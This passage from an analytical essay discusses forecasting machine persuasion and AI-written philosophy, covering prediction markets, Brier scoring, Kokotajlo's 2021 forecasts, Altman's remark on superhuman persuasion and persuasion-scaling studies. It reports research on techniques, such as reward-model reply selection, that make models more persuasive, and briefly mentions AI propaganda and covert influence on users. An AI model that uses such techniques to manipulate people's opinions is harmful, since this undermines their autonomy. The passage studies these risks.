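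The claims in such an argument also depend on one another, which the benchmarks hardly test. Suppose a chatbot tells Maria that free buses would reduce traffic, that less traffic would mean cleaner air, and that cleaner air would save the health service money. If she shows that most new passengers used to walk, the chatbot has to withdraw the claim about traffic and the two that depend on it. The linked prices in Hy-MultiTurn depend on one another in the same way, but the user states the formula. In an argument, speakers often leave the links unstated and may disagree about whether one claim depends on another.

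Long arguments are hard to score for the same reason. An objection may have several reasonable replies, including a concession, a distinction or better evidence, whereas a price has one correct value. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 16 benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* and found that none gives credit for helping users check what a model has told them. Someone deciding whether to accept a long argument would need that help.

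New arguments may be especially hard to sustain. Lee and colleagues attribute some failures to what a model learned in training, which can outweigh what the user has said. When a chatbot defends a familiar case for free buses, its training mostly leads it back to points that fit. But if it has worked out an unfamiliar case with Maria over fifty messages, its training would lead it back to the usual one.

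## How forecasts about machine arguments are made and how they have fared

We can only forecast whether a later model could sustain a new argument for weeks. People have been making predictions about machine persuasion and machine philosophy since at least 2021. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so we can compare those predictions with what happened.

Many opinions about AI are too vague to test. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, points out that nobody can refute "AIs can never reason", whereas the prediction that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go could turn out to be wrong. He also wants forecasts to be calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. He posted about 30 questions for readers to answer with probabilities or ranges, and offered to email them a reminder of their answers every January until 2030.

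### From a question to a score

A forecaster might ask whether a language model will write a new and persuasive argument for free buses by the end of 2028. She begins with resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the answer is yes. They might require that the model write the argument from one request that names only the topic, that nobody edit the result, and that three transport historians search for an earlier version and find none. In a test with 2,000 randomly assigned readers, the argument might also have to shift opinion at least three points more than the best familiar argument does. She should also specify how the question will be resolved if nobody runs the test.

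Small changes to these rules can affect her forecast more than anything she knows about AI. For example, a probable No could become a probable Yes if the rules allow 100 attempts and let a person pick the best one.

Next she looks for comparable past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. If the answer was yes for 8 of 20 earlier questions about whether a model would complete some intellectual task by a deadline, she could start from 40%. Her starting estimate would be higher if she drew the cases from mathematics, where models have solved many open problems, than if she drew them from philosophy.

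The forecaster then extends a measured trend. If experts had found that 1 in 100 of the best model's arguments were both new and persuasive in 2025, and 2 in 100 in 2026, and the share kept doubling every year, it would reach 8 in 100 in 2028. Nobody seems to have made such measurements, and they would be hard to make without a valid measure of historical novelty. For now, forecasters can extend a trend in persuasion but not in novelty.

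Her two starting points, 40% and 8%, are far apart, so she has to use judgement. She might trust the trend more because it concerns the right task, allow for the possibility that developers will start training models to be original, and settle on 15%.

Once the date has passed, she can calculate a Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

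Here N is the number of questions, p_i is the probability she gave for question i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Her 15% forecast would score 0.15², or about 0.02, if no model succeeded, and (0.15 − 1)², or about 0.72, if one did. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence about her skill, because an event with a true probability of 15% still happens about one time in seven.

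### Pfau's market on encyclopedia-worthy philosophy

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions like this. A Yes share pays out only if the answer is yes, so a price of 16% means traders as a group put the chance at about 16%.

The AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau wrote the Manifold question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* He planned to recruit three judges in late 2025 who had a philosophy degree or were studying for one. Each judge would read short summaries of four ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI system, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with each. The market would resolve Yes if at least two judges ranked the AI idea third or higher.

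Third out of four is a low bar. A judge who ranked the ideas at random would put the AI idea last a quarter of the time, and so would pass it with probability 0.75. If three judges each pass the idea independently with probability p, the probability that at least two pass it is 3p² − 2p³, which is about 84% when p = 0.75. So if the judges could see no difference in quality, the market would very probably resolve Yes.

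Traders thought this much less likely. The price on Manifold was 26% in November 2024 and 17% in April 2025. It fell to 15% at some point in 2025, and was 19% on 13 December and 16% a day later. A probability of 16% corresponds to p of about 0.25, so traders who looked only at the ranking would have had to think each judge had about a 75% chance of putting the AI idea last.

One commenter, apparently Pfau himself, thought the price was too low. He guessed that models two or more generations ahead would match the encyclopedia's ideas, at least for a casual reader, and that an encyclopedia idea would therefore beat a current model's idea 75% of the time. The AI idea would then have a 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, chance of winning at least one of three comparisons. Putting 0.58 into the formula for two passes gives about 62%. He rounded this to 60% and suspected it was an overestimate.

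The calculated pass rate was probably too high, because the calculation treats the three comparisons as independent. They all involve the same AI idea, so if it loses one because it is dull, it will probably lose the others too. If all four ideas were equally good, the calculation would give a pass rate of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but the true rate would be 75%, because the AI idea would have a one-in-four chance of coming last.

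A better model keeps the 75% win rate but has the judge rank the ideas by repeatedly picking the best one left, with each encyclopedia idea three times as likely to be picked as the AI idea. The AI idea comes last with a probability of 9/10 × 6/7 × 3/4, or 58%. It passes the other 42% of the time, and the market resolves Yes with a probability of about 38%.

The rest of the gap between 38% and 16% may come from the originality rule. Pfau required the AI ideas to be at least as distinct from existing ones as one section of the encyclopedia is from another. He said the answer would be No if the system produced only ideas already online or in the literature. A trader who accepted the 38% but gave the system a 42% chance of meeting this rule would get 16% (0.38 × 0.42). At least one trader sold his Yes shares when Pfau clarified the rule, because he had bet that the system would produce a plausible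 idea, not necessarily a new one.

The rules on novelty were unusually careful. Each summary would describe the most similar earlier work Pfau could find. For an encyclopedia idea, this meant work published before the idea was, so that the judges wouldn't mark down Saul Kripke's ideas, for example, for resembling later work they had influenced. Prompts could not contain ideas from the same subfield. But one person's search can easily miss a precedent, and Pfau said that beyond some light filtering, the judges would have to assess originality themselves. The judges were supposed to be unfamiliar with the encyclopedia's ideas, which makes the ranking fairer but also makes it harder for them to recognize when a machine-generated idea isn't new.

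Pfau accepted a trader's suggestion that the judges should choose and summarise the encyclopedia ideas for one another, so that he couldn't favour the AI by picking dull ones. Pfau had been betting in the market, and in November 2025 he promised to stop before the test began. In mid-December he posted draft instructions for the judges and asked for comments by the next day. The market was due to close on 2 January 2026. No official resolution has been found, nor any report that the judges did the ranking.

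Nobody can score the traders without an outcome. Their 16% forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.03 if the market resolved No and 0.71 if it resolved Yes. A forecaster who relied on random ranking and said 84% would score about 0.71 for No and 0.03 for Yes.

Even an official Yes would be weak evidence. The chance of a Yes would be 84% if the AI ideas were as good as the encyclopedia's, and 38% if they lost three comparisons in four. A Yes would therefore raise the odds of equal quality, relative to the worse case, by a factor of only about 2.2. Pfau warned traders about this noise. He also planned to choose the AI ideas most likely to succeed, so the test was about what a system can do when a person selects its best work.

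### A journal article, or a new philosophy

Two other markets have later deadlines. Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* is about whether an AI system will get an original article of at least 3,000 words into a prestigious philosophy journal. One of 26 listed journals must accept the article after blind review, without knowing that a machine wrote it. People may submit the article and make changes that referees demand, but they may not suggest the topic or help with the content, research or prose. The market probability was 49% in April 2025 and 45% in June.

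Manifold's *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?* has a much looser rule. It resolves Yes if an AI system produces a work that more than 30% of polled Manifold users, or "a significant fraction of academia", consider a novel philosophical theory, way of thinking or framework. The market probability was 86% in July 2025. Pfau asked in the comments for clearer criteria, arguing that coming up with an idea as interesting as longtermism is much easier than making it as popular. He seems to have written his own question in response.

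| | Pfau's market | Journal market | New-philosophy market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | End of 2025 | End of 2028 | Before 2030 |
| Human help | Any prompting, but no ideas from the same subfield; a person picks the best ideas | None with the content, including the topic | Not specified |
| Judge of originality | Pfau and three judges | Editors and blind referees | Polled Manifold users or academics |
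| Price | 26% (November 2024), 16% (14 December 2025) | 49% (April 2025), 45% (June 2025) | 86% (July 2025) |
| Would Goldstein's article qualify? | No | No | Unclear |

The later date explains only a small part of the difference between 45% and 86%. If the chance of success were the same every year, 45% over three and a half years would mean about 16% a year, and adding 2029 would raise the total to about 54%. Models will probably improve, so the chance may be higher in 2029, but it would have to be about 75% (0.41/0.55) for the later date alone to raise the total to 86%. Most of the difference must come from the other rules, or from the two markets having attracted different traders.

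The article that Claude mostly wrote for *Philosophy & Public Affairs* shows how much those rules matter. It doesn't meet the journal market's conditions, and so leaves the question open, because Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis and some of the arguments, the editor knew about Claude's part, and the journal isn't on the list. If the market had allowed human help, open review and any leading journal, the article could have moved it from 45% to a Yes resolution in August 2026.

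The article came too late for Pfau's market, and it would not have qualified anyway, because Goldstein's thesis was presumably an idea from the same subfield. It is less clear whether the article would count in the market on new philosophy. One trader asked whether an idea would count if the prompt had strongly hinted at it, and the rules still don't cover this. An article defending one thesis is also much less than a new framework, though 30% of poll respondents might still accept it as one. A winning essay in the AI Philosophy Competition would raise the same doubts in the market on new philosophy. It would not qualify for the journal market, because entrants may guide the model and no journal has to accept the essay.

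The journal market also depends on whether someone will submit a model's paper as their own and later reveal the truth. One commenter objected that an academic would have to risk their career to do this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model will be able to write such a paper in time, and a 60% chance that, if so, someone will submit it and confess. The market should then trade at 48%. Daily Nous reported that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has since decided to prohibit AI-authored content. If bans at other journals cut the second figure to 30%, the price should fall to 24%, even though the models would be no worse. A journal with a ban could still cause the market to resolve Yes, because a paper counts even if the editors withdraw it after learning that a model wrote it.

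The system may make any number of submissions, which raises its chance of success, as long as it sends each paper to one journal at a time. If each submission had a 5% chance of acceptance, 30 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 79% of the time. But the rules also exclude largely mathematical papers, which lowers the chance of success because models are likely to do best on formal topics.

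All the prices for these two markets predate Goldstein's article and are well over a year old. They are useful for comparing rules, but they don't show what traders believe in October 2026.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years of AI. He later founded the AI Futures Project and led the work on *AI 2027*, a similar story about superhuman AI. The 2021 essay gave few probabilities, so nobody can calculate its Brier score, but readers have graded it claim by claim.

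*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) reports grades for 35 of that forecast's predictions about 2022 to 2024. The grader marked 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. He spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. The technical claims seemed to him more accurate than those about society.

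The predictions about persuasion fit that pattern. Kokotajlo expected developers to train models on polls showing whether a piece of content pushed people towards an opinion, and political campaigns to use these models heavily before the 2024 American election. Researchers built something similar for the British *Levers* experiments of 2024 and 2025, and found that choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion made open models more persuasive. The technique therefore worked about when he expected, but the experiments don't show how much campaigns have used it.

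He also predicted a vast increase in AI propaganda from 2024, with censorship and personalised filter bubbles so strong that Western liberals and conservatives would be using separate technology by 2026. He told Collier (2026), who went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, also counts this among the essay's errors.

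Kokotajlo isn't sure how far off his forecast was, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He told Collier that the effect might be as big as he had predicted or close to zero. He had usually explained the miss by saying that governments and campaigns were slow to adopt the technology, but he had begun to doubt this. He thought he might also have been wrong to assume that technology companies would keep openly favouring the political left, which in his story drove conservatives to build their own systems. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would also have to measure whether their views were changing, which is hard outside an experiment.

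A forecast can be right about how persuasive language models will be and still be wrong about the social effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that reach can matter more than skill in mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive messages are. A chatbot that moves opinions by ten points has little effect on an election if few voters want to discuss politics with it for a quarter of an hour. Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which a quietly arguing chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinion, is consistent with this.

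Two of Kokotajlo's smaller predictions also concern arguments. He expected that in 2025 AI would become good at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. The AI system Cicero reached that level in 2022, though as he remembers it, Cicero matched human players only when they didn't know it was a machine. He also predicted that at least one popular post on LessWrong, a forum for long arguments about AI and rationality, would turn out to have been mostly written by AI. Neither he nor Collier could remember such a case. An author would have little reason to admit this, so the prediction is hard to settle.

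A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 2,500. Kokotajlo knew this and defends writing such stories as a supplement to ordinary forecasting. Writing out each step can show that an outcome is more plausible than it seemed, or that its parts don't fit together.

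### Altman on superhuman persuasion

The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces a post from 25 October 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

Altman predicted an order of events but gave no probability and no date by which to judge the prediction. It would be wrong if general intelligence came first. The strange outcomes he mentioned are too vague to check.

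If "superhuman" means better than skilled humans in a text conversation, the expert contests of 2026 are good evidence that the first half has come true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that, among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The researchers estimated that a new persuader from any of the groups in the first two experiments would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the models' average. That estimate assumes that persuasive skill follows a bell curve, so it is weak evidence about how models would compare with an exceptionally persuasive politician.

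By a stricter definition, the prediction has not come true. Models that had to write at human speed and length only tied with the coached debaters, so their arguments were not shown to be better than the best human ones. An average effect of 13.9 points, most of which disappears within months, is also far from the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything, which is what "superhuman persuasion" suggests to many people.

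Altman's predicted order of events still looks right on the first meaning, since few people would have called any model superhuman at general intelligence when the study appeared in June 2026. Whether persuasion came "well before" depends on when superhuman general intelligence arrives. Cowen (2025) reports in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that by October 2025 Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. The contests don't test for accidental persuasion, because every model in them was instructed to persuade.

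### What surveys asked

AI researchers in a survey of 2,778 regarded large-scale manipulation of public opinion as one of the most concerning and plausible risks from future AI. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) cites this survey and a poll in which majorities in all 29 countries surveyed were worried about the same risk.

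These answers report how worried the experts were, and an expert can be very worried about something with a 5% chance of happening. They also have no date or threshold, so no experiment could show that the experts were wrong. A survey in 2024 could have asked for the probability that, by the end of 2026, a model would move opinions at least three points further than elite debaters in a text conversation. The contests would have settled that question, since the models led by 4.6 points.

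Surveys with questions of this kind exist for other abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses one in which people forecast a year of AI progress. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned real-world effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public perception. Forecasters who did well on such questions might not do well on questions about arguments, because measuring a change of opinion requires recruiting people.

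### Extending the trend in model size

A forecaster could have made a numerical forecast in 2024 using the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues measured with single messages from 24 models. The gain was 1.26 points per natural-log unit of model size, or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase (1.26 × ln 10), with an interval from about 1.5 to 4.3.

The trend also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 in the slope. A tenfold increase in model size would add only about 0.9 points on an issue one standard deviation below the average, and about 4.9 points on an issue one standard deviation above it. Developers also don't publish the sizes of their leading models. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while unconfirmed reports put them at over a trillion. The results held up under both assumptions, but a forecaster would also have had to guess the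 size of models that didn't exist yet.

Larger models seemed to gain mainly by writing coherently for the assigned side, and the leading models already did this perfectly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore concluded that single messages faced an "imminent ceiling" of roughly 12 points. None of the 24 models had been significantly better than the human messages, so a forecaster who applied this conclusion to machine persuasion in general would have expected models in 2026 to be about as persuasive as good human writers.

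*Levers* then measured the effects of several changes unrelated to model size. For each change, the table shows how much larger a model would have to be to gain as many points, both on the 2024 trend and on the shallower trend found in *Levers* (1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation).

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in parameters, 2024 trend | Equivalent increase in computation, *Levers* trend |
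|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 10 times | 70 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.26 | 6 times | 26 times |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 6 times | 29 times |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 | 16 times | 160 times |

These equivalents are rough because the slopes are uncertain and the 2024 trend comes from Americans who read single messages. The gains also overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied together. But each gain matched that from a very expensive increase in model size, and a developer or user could get most of them without training a larger model from scratch.

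A trend across model sizes could not have revealed these gains, because the 2024 experiment deliberately kept the other factors fixed, which is the right way to isolate the effect of size. The researchers gave all the open models the same post-training, with 10,000 general examples unrelated to persuasion. They used three plain prompts that asked for a persuasive text of about 200 words. Readers saw one message and couldn't reply.

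Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that training a model to persuade might raise the ceiling, and listed conversation, personalisation, fine-tuning and better prompts as things to test next. Personalisation turned out to add little. In the expert contests, models responding at full speed moved opinions by 13.9 points, which is above the supposed ceiling, though this was in conversations with British participants.

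The 2024 forecast has held up fairly well for the case it covered. When the models in the contests had to write short messages at human speed, they did no better than the coached debaters.
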